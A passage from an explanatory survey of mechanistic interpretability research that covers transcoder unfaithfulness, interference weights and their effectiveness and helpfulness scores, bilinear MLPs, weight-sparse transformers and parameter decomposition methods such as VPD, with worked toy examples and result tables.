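During training, the researcher ran the features both with and without masks. The loss penalised reconstruction errors in both cases, differences between the masked and unmasked features, and the number of connections. The penalty on differences was meant to keep the sparse version from solving the task differently.

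Reconstruction improved as the number of connections increased. With a median of about 100 connections per feature, many of the features and connections that the researcher inspected made sense, such as a feature for capitalised words after "of". But a large share of the features were never active, which probably explains part of the poor reconstruction. A hundred connections per feature is a lot to interpret, and the researcher expected obvious benefits only below about 20. Some features may have many connections because the dictionary has split a useful concept, such as animals, into separate features for elephants, lizards and cats. The method still takes attention patterns from the original model, a limitation it shares with attribution graphs.

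### Same output, different mechanism

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) raises the more basic problem that a transcoder can reproduce an MLP's output with a different mechanism. Olah compares this to sorting. Many algorithms put a list in the same order, so we can't tell from the sorted list which one produced it.

The earlier acronym neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + p - 1.5)$ from an acronym feature $a$ and an open parenthesis feature $p$. Suppose the full name always comes just before the parenthesis in the training text, as in "North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO". A feature $n$ for the full name is then active whenever $p$ is. A transcoder could compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + n - 1.5)$ instead and make no errors.

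| Text or intervention | MLP neuron | Transcoder feature |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Open parenthesis feature ablated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Full name feature ablated | 0.5 | 0 |

An attribution graph would trace the acronym feature to the full name, although the MLP uses the parenthesis. More accurate reconstruction on the same text wouldn't fix this, because it is already perfect. Adding training text with acronyms in parentheses but without the full name could. Training the transcoder to match the MLP's slopes as well as its outputs might also help. In this example, the neuron's slope is 1 for the parenthesis and 0 for the name, while the transcoder's slopes are the reverse. But slopes describe only small changes, so matching them wouldn't guarantee the same response to an ablation.

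The sparsity penalty can also lead a cross-layer transcoder to learn a different mechanism from the model's. Suppose the first MLP produces an output of size 1, which causes the second to produce an output of size 3. Separate transcoders would need an active feature in each layer. With $c = 1$ in the tanh penalty, the total penalty for these two features is $\tanh(1) + \tanh(3) \approx 1.76$. For a single first-layer feature that writes both outputs, it is only $\tanh(\sqrt{1^2 + 3^2}) \approx 1.00$. Training therefore favours the single feature, although it hides the second MLP's dependence on the first.

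*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this failure in a toy Boolean model with a known circuit. The transcoder replaced a multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same output. Something similar may happen in the Copenhagen example. With separate transcoders, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce one another over several layers, but this interaction disappears from the cross-layer graph. If the interaction also occurs in the original model, the cross-layer graph misrepresents the mechanism.

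Using a separate transcoder for each layer avoids this shortcut, but the graphs are less complete. On one prompt about patent interviews, Ameisen and colleagues traced 61% of the influence on the output back to the input tokens with a cross-layer transcoder, but only 37% with separate ones. The separate transcoders also weren't clearly better at predicting the effects of interventions. Their errors were smaller one layer after a change, but in the largest transcoders the errors grew slightly faster over the following layers.

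Ameisen and colleagues hope that training on varied text and reconstructing every layer's MLP output, instead of only the final prediction, makes the transcoder less likely to use different mechanisms from the original model. They acknowledge that neither guarantees faithfulness, and suggest that future methods could train for it directly. Making the transcoder larger doesn't seem to be enough. In their tests on the 18-layer model, larger transcoders had smaller reconstruction errors, but the largest seemed to match the original model's response to interventions slightly less well.

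## Which weights between features affect the model's predictions?

Even if a transcoder worked exactly as the MLP does, some virtual weights would be meaningless, because its features would still overlap in the residual stream. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies these interference weights, which are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

### Interference between perfect features

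Take three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, as in the earlier example of superposition. Suppose a network only has to pass each feature on unchanged. The intended weights from the input features to the outputs, and the virtual weights that the network actually has, are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

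Six of the nine virtual weights have no role in the intended circuit. Better features wouldn't remove these weights, because the features are already exactly right.

Ablating the weights one at a time shows which ones matter. The table gives output 1 after a ReLU, with every active feature at strength 1.

| Active features | Correct output 1 | Actual output 1 | Without the weight from feature 1 | Without the weight from feature 2 |
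|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Removing the weight from feature 1 causes errors, while removing the weight from feature 2 never makes the output worse and corrects it when both features are active.

Olah and colleagues applied the same test to a trained network with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They also trained a second copy from a different random seed. The real weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other.

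In language models, real and interference weights can overlap in size, so ignoring the small ones doesn't reliably separate the two. To reproduce this overlap, Olah and colleagues trained a network to imitate a known circuit, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ax + v)$, while compressing 128 features into 16 dimensions. Only about 200 of the 16,384 entries in $A$ are nonzero. The real and interference weights in the trained network overlapped in size, but a weight's effect on the loss predicted whether it belonged to the intended circuit.

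Testing weights one at a time can miss their combined effects, as with redundant heads. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this network and learned a ranking of all its virtual weights together. When they kept only the highest-ranked weights, the loss fell below that of the full network, so the interference had been making its predictions worse. To reproduce the original behaviour, they had to freeze one of the network's two weight matrices during training.

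Subtracting the interference may not recover the intended circuit, because the weights that circuits share aren't always the sum of the weights each circuit needs. Olah and colleagues give the example of a network that has to double two features pointing in opposite directions along one dimension. A single weight of 2 doubles both, whereas adding a separate weight of 2 for each would give 4. Some methods split a model's weights into parts that sum to the original. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody has tested whether such a method can separate circuits from interference when the interference is known.

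### A small language model with 331 million virtual weights

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a one-layer transformer trained on about 98 million tokens of English text and code. The model has 2.9 million parameters, a 256-dimensional residual stream and four attention heads. It has no normalisation, so the weights along each linear path multiply to a fixed value.

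They replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features, then calculated every virtual weight between the model's inputs, features and logits. The inputs are 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, and each token has one logit.

| Connection | Virtual weights (millions) |
|---|---|
| Input → logit | 21.0 |
| Input → feature | 21.0 |
| Feature → logit | 16.8 |
| Input → attention head → logit | 83.9 |
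| Input → attention head → feature | 83.9 |
| Input paired with input, for attention scores | 104.9 |

The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the original model. With the transcoder's errors added back, the expanded model makes exactly the same predictions as the original.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much removing it would change the model's output probabilities, measured by KL divergence. For a weight $w$ from a source of strength $s$ to the logit of token $j$, which has probability $p_j$, this is

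$$\tfrac12\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j(1-p_j)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a large sample of text. A large weight can have a low score if the token it promotes is always very unlikely. For example, suppose the source always has a strength of 1. A weight of 2 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 scores about 0.0002, while a weight of 0.5 to a token with a probability of 0.3 scores about 0.026. The smaller weight is about 130 times as effective.

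Effectiveness doesn't show whether the change improves the prediction. For that, Turner and colleagues use helpfulness, the average rise in the loss when they ablate the weight. For a weight to a logit, the change at one position is

$$\ln\!\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + \begin{cases} sw & \text{if } j \text{ is the next token,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the example with a weight of 0.5 and a probability of 0.3, ablation raises the loss by 0.37 when the token is correct and lowers it by 0.13 when it isn't. The weight therefore lowers the average loss if the token comes next more than about a quarter of the time. A positive weight to a token that never comes next can only raise the loss.

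### The largest weight from "IN"

Given "ACETYLCHOLIN", which ends in the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the logits promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so any effect this weight has on the output makes the prediction worse. Its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths keep "utions" unlikely.

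Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness moves "E" up to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often. The other top tokens are also plausible upper-case continuations. This example is strong evidence of interference because both ends of the connection are tokens, not transcoder features, so the problem can't come from badly chosen features.

Only some large weights are misleading. One feature for Chinese text has its largest weights to the Chinese full stop and to pieces of Chinese characters, and these weights are very helpful. But a feature for the ends of French and other European words has its largest weights to Arabic-script tokens. Ranking by effectiveness places those weights lower, though some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones.

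Effectiveness also helped to explain a feature that is active on line breaks in code. Its largest positive inputs come from token positions, but position has little net effect because it reaches the feature along two paths that almost cancel out. The weight from the line break token is only weakly positive. The most effective inputs include other whitespace tokens, which have strong negative weights. The feature receives information through attention that the text is code, and the negative weights keep it from being active on spaces and tabs in code.

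### How many weights can be removed?

To look for a general pattern, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from all six groups. The most effective weights were all helpful, and in each group the most effective one was at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight. Weights of moderate effectiveness were a mix of helpful and harmful. Size was a less reliable guide to helpfulness, with no consistent gap between the largest helpful weights and the largest harmful ones.

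They then removed weights in order, starting with those with the least effect, and measured the loss on new text. The full model's loss was 3.38 nats per token (a nat is the unit for loss calculated with natural logarithms).

| Weights removed | Weights left (millions) | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 | 0.07 |

The last row corresponds to a rise in perplexity of about 7%. Removing the smallest weights first did much more damage. But even the most heavily pruned version in the table has 17 times as many weights as the original model has parameters. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1% of the weights, roughly the original number of parameters, the model performed much worse.

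A better ranking probably wouldn't solve this, because too many of the weights are helpful. In a larger random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, which would mean about 158 million helpful weights in the whole model. Many of these effects are tiny or too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but counting only the statistically significant ones still leaves tens of millions.

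A less strict standard is to keep the weights that provide most of the total helpfulness. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the weights provide 90% of it, and 13.6% provide 99%. The smaller set would contain about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, so removing many together could have a different effect.

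Turner and colleagues think the most promising way to get a simpler description is to use a different set of units. The description might then, for example, group tokens by language or part of speech instead of listing separate connections for thousands of them. Some of their transcoder's features have several unrelated meanings, and the attention heads probably do too.

### The scores depend on text

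Both scores require running the model, so neither can be used to read a circuit from the weights alone. Turner and colleagues used about 537 million tokens to measure effectiveness and a billion to measure the helpfulness of their random samples, roughly five and ten times as much text as they used to train the model. Measuring helpfulness takes so much text because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so its average effect is small.

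Relying on text gives up part of the advantage of studying weights, because a weight that matters only in a rare situation will look ineffective if the sampled text doesn't include that situation. Olah and colleagues also mention a hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. They think researchers can probably ignore these weights when studying whether a model has the intended goals, but they aren't fully convinced.

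### Cheaper scores for larger models

Measuring helpfulness for every weight is expensive even in this tiny model. A cheaper approach is to weight each connection by how often, and how strongly, its two features are active together. One such score is target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

$$V_{st}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]},$$

where $V_{st}$ is the virtual weight from feature $s$ to feature $t$, and $a_s$ and $a_t$ are their strengths. If two features are never active together, the score is 0, however large the virtual weight. If the weight is 0.5 and the source has a strength of 4 whenever the target is active, the score is 2.

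This can remove many meaningless connections, but it also removes some important ones. If one feature always keeps another switched off through a strong negative weight, that weight gets a score of 0 because the two features are never active together. Turner and colleagues avoid this in their effectiveness score by calculating whether removing the weight would switch the second feature on. In the toy network that Arora and colleagues rebuilt, TWERA was much worse than their learned ranking at finding the intended weights.

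Some filtering seems necessary in larger models. Golimblevskaia and colleagues examined a transcoder feature whose strongest connections to tokens were to "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which were unrelated to when the feature was active. On the prompt "The team completed all", the feature's largest input came from "all". The second largest came from an earlier feature, and that connection was also among the strongest in the weights.

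In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner tested whether TWERA can help predict what a feature does. In one example, two features both seem to represent green, but one connects mainly to later features for numerical colour codes and the other to later features for colour names. The model changed its answer about the colour of grass from "Green" to "Red" only when they suppressed the green feature connected to colour names. Suppressing the other green feature changed the model's answer when they asked for green's numerical code.

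They then made ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, with only one in each group that changed the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to change the answer. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing averages 0.5. It scored 0.457 when it saw only examples of text that activated each feature. Adding the later features with the highest TWERA scores improved this to 0.381, while adding the output tokens that each feature promotes most improved it only to 0.446. With all three kinds of information, it scored 0.355. The connections therefore seem to contain useful information, but ten groups is a small test and the predictions were still often wrong.

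## Can the model's own weights be made easier to read?

Transcoders make a trained model's MLPs easier to interpret, but many of the resulting virtual weights are interference. Researchers can instead design a new model's architecture or training to make its weights easier to interpret, or they can split an existing model's weights into simpler parts.

### An MLP that multiplies pairs of inputs

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied MLPs that have no activation function. A bilinear MLP passes its input $x$ through two matrices, multiplies the results entry by entry, and applies a third matrix $P$:

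$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) = P\,g(x).$$

Most recent models already include this multiplication, but they apply a nonlinear function to one of the two factors first. Without that function, neuron $a$ computes

$$g_a(x) = (w_a \cdot x)(v_a \cdot x) = \sum_{i,j} w_{ai}v_{aj}\,x_i x_j .$$

Each neuron is therefore a weighted sum of products of two inputs, and the weights are the same on every text. Since $x_i x_j = x_j x_i$, we can average the weights for the two orders:

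$$b_{aij} = \tfrac12\,(w_{ai}v_{aj} + w_{aj}v_{ai}).$$

These numbers form a third-order tensor, which is like a matrix but has three indices, one for the neuron and two for the inputs. The tensor describes the layer exactly.

To find out what makes the layer write along a certain direction $u$, such as one that promotes ")", we add up the neurons' matrices $B_a$, weighting each by how much its neuron writes along $u$. If $p_a$ is neuron $a$'s column of $P$, then

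$$Q = \sum_a (u \cdot p_a)\,B_a, \qquad u \cdot \mathrm{MLP}(x) = x^{\top}Qx = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(e_i \cdot x)^2 .$$

The last step works because $Q$ is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors $e_i$ with real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. Each eigenvector is an input direction we can inspect separately, and the ones with the largest eigenvalues usually matter most.

Consider the earlier neuron for acronyms inside parentheses, with $a$ for the acronym feature and $p$ for the open parenthesis feature. A bilinear neuron can compute their product, $ap$. Its matrix is

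$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues of $\tfrac12$ for the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ and $-\tfrac12$ for the direction $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$.

| Acronym $a$ | Open parenthesis $p$ | From the positive eigenvector | From the negative eigenvector | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
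| 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

When only one feature is active, the two contributions cancel. So even a very strong acronym feature can't activate this neuron outside parentheses, though it could activate the ReLU neuron.

### Reading digits and negations

Pearce and colleagues first trained small bilinear networks to recognise handwritten digits. They used the direction for each digit's logit as $u$ and displayed the eigenvectors as images. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors detect its horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two detect its lower part. Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues were far from zero, and discarding all but a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The strongest eigenvectors were similar across networks trained from different random starting weights, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9.

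The eigenvectors could also reveal overfitting. In networks trained without added noise, some eigenvectors focused on pixels near the edge of the image, which handwritten digits almost never cover. Pearce and colleagues used these eigenvectors to build a pattern of edge pixels that made the network misread digits. They didn't have to run the network to build it, or search for a pattern that worked. Reading weights is attractive because it allows this kind of prediction about unusual inputs.

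For language, they trained a six-layer transformer with 33 million parameters on simple stories, then trained sparse autoencoders on the inputs and outputs of its MLPs. They selected one clear example, an output feature that promotes positive words such as "good" after a negation. The largest weights to this feature are for pairs of a negation feature and a feature that promotes negative words. Neither kind of feature has much effect alone, so the circuit resembles the acronym example. The circuit has one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66). A prediction from the two corresponding eigenvectors correlated with the feature's strength at 0.66, and at 0.76 for large activations.

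They checked how common such simple structure is in two larger models, with 162 million and 335 million parameters, trained on web text. For most output features, predictions from the top two eigenvectors had a correlation above 0.75 with the feature's actual activations on tokens where it was active. However, the result depends heavily on the autoencoder. For one layer of the largest model, training the autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error barely changed.

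Bilinear MLPs perform almost as well as MLPs with the usual SwiGLU activation. On the simple stories, a SwiGLU model reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% less data, but with equal training time the two had almost the same loss (1.336 and 1.337). An existing SwiGLU model can also be made bilinear. SwiGLU uses the function $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(\beta x)$, which becomes $x/2$ when $\beta = 0$. Pearce and colleagues gradually lowered $\beta$ to 0 in TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and continued training. After 400 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained on the same text with its activation function unchanged. They report only the loss of the converted model, so it's unclear whether its weights are as easy to interpret as those of a model that was bilinear from the start.

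The tensor describes only one layer. Two bilinear MLPs in a row can produce products of four inputs, and three can produce products of eight. Attention and normalisation are still nonlinear. In deeper models, the analysis needs autoencoders to supply meaningful output directions, so it still depends on a sample of text.

### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, changed the training instead. They trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code, and after every training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and reduced the number kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also set all but the largest quarter of activations to zero at many points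 in the model.

With so few weights, a neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which the researchers call channels. This makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many channels.

To compare circuits, they wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. A node in their circuits is one neuron, one coordinate of a head's query, key or value, or one residual channel that a layer reads or writes. An edge is a single nonzero weight. They trained an on–off mask for every node to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for each node kept, and replaced the removed nodes with their average values over the training data. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.86 for the right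 answer.

Each circuit is sufficient for its task in the sense that it reaches the target loss with every other node ablated. Gao and colleagues also tested whether the circuits are necessary by ablating only a circuit's nodes in the full model, which severely damaged performance. At the same task loss, the circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those from a dense model that predicted code equally well.

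These tests could still be stricter. In early experiments, they were much harder to pass when the nodes outside a circuit were replaced with values from random text instead of averages. The researchers also rescaled each pruned circuit's logits to improve its calibration.

### A circuit for nested lists

One task is to decide whether a Python list should end with "]" or "]]". The circuit that Gao and colleagues extracted has three steps:

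1. The embedding of "[" writes to three residual channels.
2. A head in layer 2 combines these channels into one value, which is active at every "[". Its queries are almost zero and its keys are constant, so it attends equally to all tokens. It therefore averages the value over the context and writes the result to another channel as a measure of nesting depth.
3. A head in layer 4 uses this depth as its query. The head also has an attention sink, a learned number that takes a share of the attention but adds nothing to the output. In a flat list, the sink takes nearly all the attention. In a nested list, the query is strong enough to overcome it, and the head writes a signal that promotes "]]".

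The second step suggests how to make the model fail. In a made-up example, each "[" has a value of 1 and the layer 4 head activates when the average is above 0.15.

| Context | "[" tokens | All tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | "]", correct |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | "]]", correct |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray "[" | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | "]]", wrong |
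| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | "]", wrong |

Gao and colleagues found both kinds of error in the real model. Dense models of similar ability also made errors on long lists. The circuit therefore predicted behaviour outside the task it came from, which is stronger evidence than a low loss after pruning. The two-layer construction described earlier avoids the problem with long lists because it multiplies the average by the position number.

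Gao and colleagues did some simplification by hand to reach the final diagram, which has only seven nodes and four edges. Layer 3 also writes to the depth channel and seems to repeat layer 2's work, so they removed this contribution and increased layer 2's signal to compensate. To check this, they replaced layer 3's contribution in the full model with a multiple of layer 2's plus a constant. The model's loss on ordinary code rose by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they set the contribution to zero, so layer 3's contribution is mostly but not entirely redundant.

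This circuit would still be hard to find by reading the weights alone. Its channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the diagram have another 1,217. The circuit for closing strings is more promising. Its four main components have 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses nine of them.

### The cost of sparse weights and a bridge to dense models

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. GPUs are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, but they can't skip much work when zeros are scattered through a matrix. Making a model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made it more capable and easier to interpret. However, Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and they don't expect weight-sparse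 models to match the best dense ones.

They therefore tried using a sparse model to study a dense one. They trained the two with "bridges" before every attention and MLP layer, each with an encoder that turns dense activations into sparse ones and a decoder that does the reverse. Part of the training starts a forward pass in one model, finishes it in the other, and penalises any change in the dense model's predictions. A researcher can then change one channel in the sparse model and use the bridge to make the matching change in the dense model.

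In a four-layer dense model, switching the quotation-mark channel from double to single sharply increased the probability of a single closing quote. A similar change for predicting a colon instead of a new line had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the dense model represents the same information, but not that it uses the same circuit to compute it.

### Splitting existing weights into parts

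Parameter decomposition leaves the model unchanged and writes its weights as a sum of parts, with as few as possible needed on any input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes an earlier, attribution-based version that estimates how important each part is on an input, then runs the model with only the sum of the $k$ most important parts. Training makes this reduced model's output match the original's and makes the full set of parts add up to the original weights. It also keeps each part simple by encouraging its matrices to have low rank. In this version, each part needs as much memory as the whole model.

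The stochastic method uses much smaller parts. It splits each weight matrix into

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta ,$$

where part $c$ reads along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$, and $\Delta$ is whatever the parts fail to capture. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate mechanisms in superposition.

A second network learns to predict each part's importance $g_c$ at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. To test the predictions, the method multiplies each part by a random number between $g_c$ and 1 and measures how much the model's output changes. The lower a part's predicted importance, the more it can be scaled down, from not at all when $g_c = 1$ to complete removal when $g_c = 0$.

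This is stricter than removing all the unimportant parts at once. Suppose one part adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so the method has to count both as important. The method still doesn't solve the problem of redundant heads, because it can treat the second head as unimportant.

Bushnaq and colleagues found that random tests are too easy to pass. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage. The full loss is

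$$\beta_1 L_{\text{adversarial}} + \beta_2 L_{\text{random}} + \beta_3 L_{\text{importance}} + \beta_4 L_{\text{frequency}} + \beta_5 L_{\Delta} .$$

The first two terms penalise changes in the output, measured by KL divergence. The third penalises the total importance of the parts, and the last keeps $\Delta$ small.

The fourth term, the frequency penalty, discourages merging unrelated mechanisms. Two mechanisms that write in the same direction can fit into one part even if the model uses them on different texts. If each mechanism matters on four tokens, the importance penalty counts eight uses whether or not they share a part. The frequency penalty multiplies a part's number of uses, $n$, by $\log_2(1 + n)$, so it totals $8\log_2 9 \approx 25.4$ for one shared part and $2 \times 4\log_2 5 \approx 18.6$ for two separate parts.

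According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the earlier methods recovered known mechanisms in toy models, including some in superposition and some that didn't line up with single neurons, heads or layers. One study also found induction heads in a transformer trained on a toy version of the induction task.

### A decomposed language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 parts, about 10,000 of which were ever used. On average, 205 parts mattered for a given token. The next table shows how well the model predicts text using different parts of its weights.

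| Weights used | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All the parts, without $\Delta$ | 2.72 |
| Random removals allowed by the importances | 2.84 |
| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 |

The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training. In the harder adversarial test, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful removals and 25 after 160 steps. These figures show that many parts marked as unimportant still matter in some combinations, though Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition needn't be completely robust to such a search.

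VPD seems to avoid splitting one concept across many parts. When the researchers allowed eight times as many parts, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the number available. VPD had no advantage over transcoders in balancing accuracy and sparsity when the methods were trained on the same objective, although it had appeared to have one at first.

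One of the circuits they studied closes an angle bracket. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Attention in layer 1 moves information about "<" to "v", mostly through parts that attend to recent tokens in any text. That information helps form a query in layer 2 that looks for an opening bracket. MLP parts in layers 2 and 3 then promote ">". Removing the most influential part in each of these two MLPs lowered the probability of ">" to 0.046, and the model shifted towards other closing symbols. These parts therefore help choose the type of bracket rather than whether to close one.

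The full circuit has 158 parts. Without the adversarial test, the same search found a circuit with only 14, which also predicted ">" but failed completely once the researchers looked for harmful removals. In a second example, the prompt was "The princess lost". A circuit with six parts gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model's 0.586, but harmful removals reduced the circuit's probability to less than 0.0005. A circuit with 150 parts kept a probability of 0.443. Many compact circuits from earlier sections might also be misleadingly small, because the methods that found them didn't include such a test.

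Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. They found a part that is active on the first character of emoticons and changed the direction in which it writes, so that the model completed emoticons with "o", as in a surprised face. Fine-tuning the same matrix on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects than the hand edit. With only 10 examples, fine-tuning caused fewer side effects than the hand edit near the emoticons but more in other text.

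### Decomposing matrices in larger models

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, made the method practical for larger models by tying each part to an activation feature. A shared encoder, much like that of a sparse autoencoder, decides which features are active at a token, and each feature switches on one part of the weight matrix. If $g_c$ is 1 when feature $c$ is active and 0 otherwise, the reconstructed output of the matrix is

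$$\hat{y} = \sum_c g_c\,(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c .$$

Training compares $\hat{y}$ with the matrix's real output, so the learning signal doesn't have to pass through the rest of the model. Another loss term trains the features to reconstruct the residual stream.

They compared the method with VPD on one matrix each from GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. For the Gemma matrix, a language model saw four texts that activated one part and one text that activated a different part, and had to pick the odd one out. It was right 62% of the time with the new method and 20% with VPD, which is no better than guessing.

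Cao and colleagues, however, left out VPD's ablation losses because these had mixed or negative effects, so training doesn't check that inactive parts can be removed in any combination. They describe a transcoder as a special case of their method, so the method may share a transcoder's main weakness, that it can produce the right output through a different mechanism from the original model's.

### What each approach has to change

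| | Bilinear MLPs | Weight-sparse transformers | Parameter decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The MLP's activation function | The training, with some changes to the architecture | Only the analysis |
| Use on an existing model | After fine-tuning | Through bridges | Directly |
| Main cost | About 6% more data | 100–1,000 times the computation | Training a decomposition for each model |
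| Scale | 335 million parameters analysed, 1.1 billion converted | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 67 million parameters for a whole model, single matrices from a model with 8 billion |

Only the bilinear MLP gives a fixed formula for how features combine inside the layer. A neuron in a weight-sparse model still applies a nonlinear function, but it has so few inputs that a researcher can often work out its behaviour by hand. VPD keeps all the original nonlinear functions between the parts it finds. To connect those parts into a circuit, Bushnaq and colleagues use gradients on one prompt at a time, so the edges can change between prompts even though the parts stay the same.
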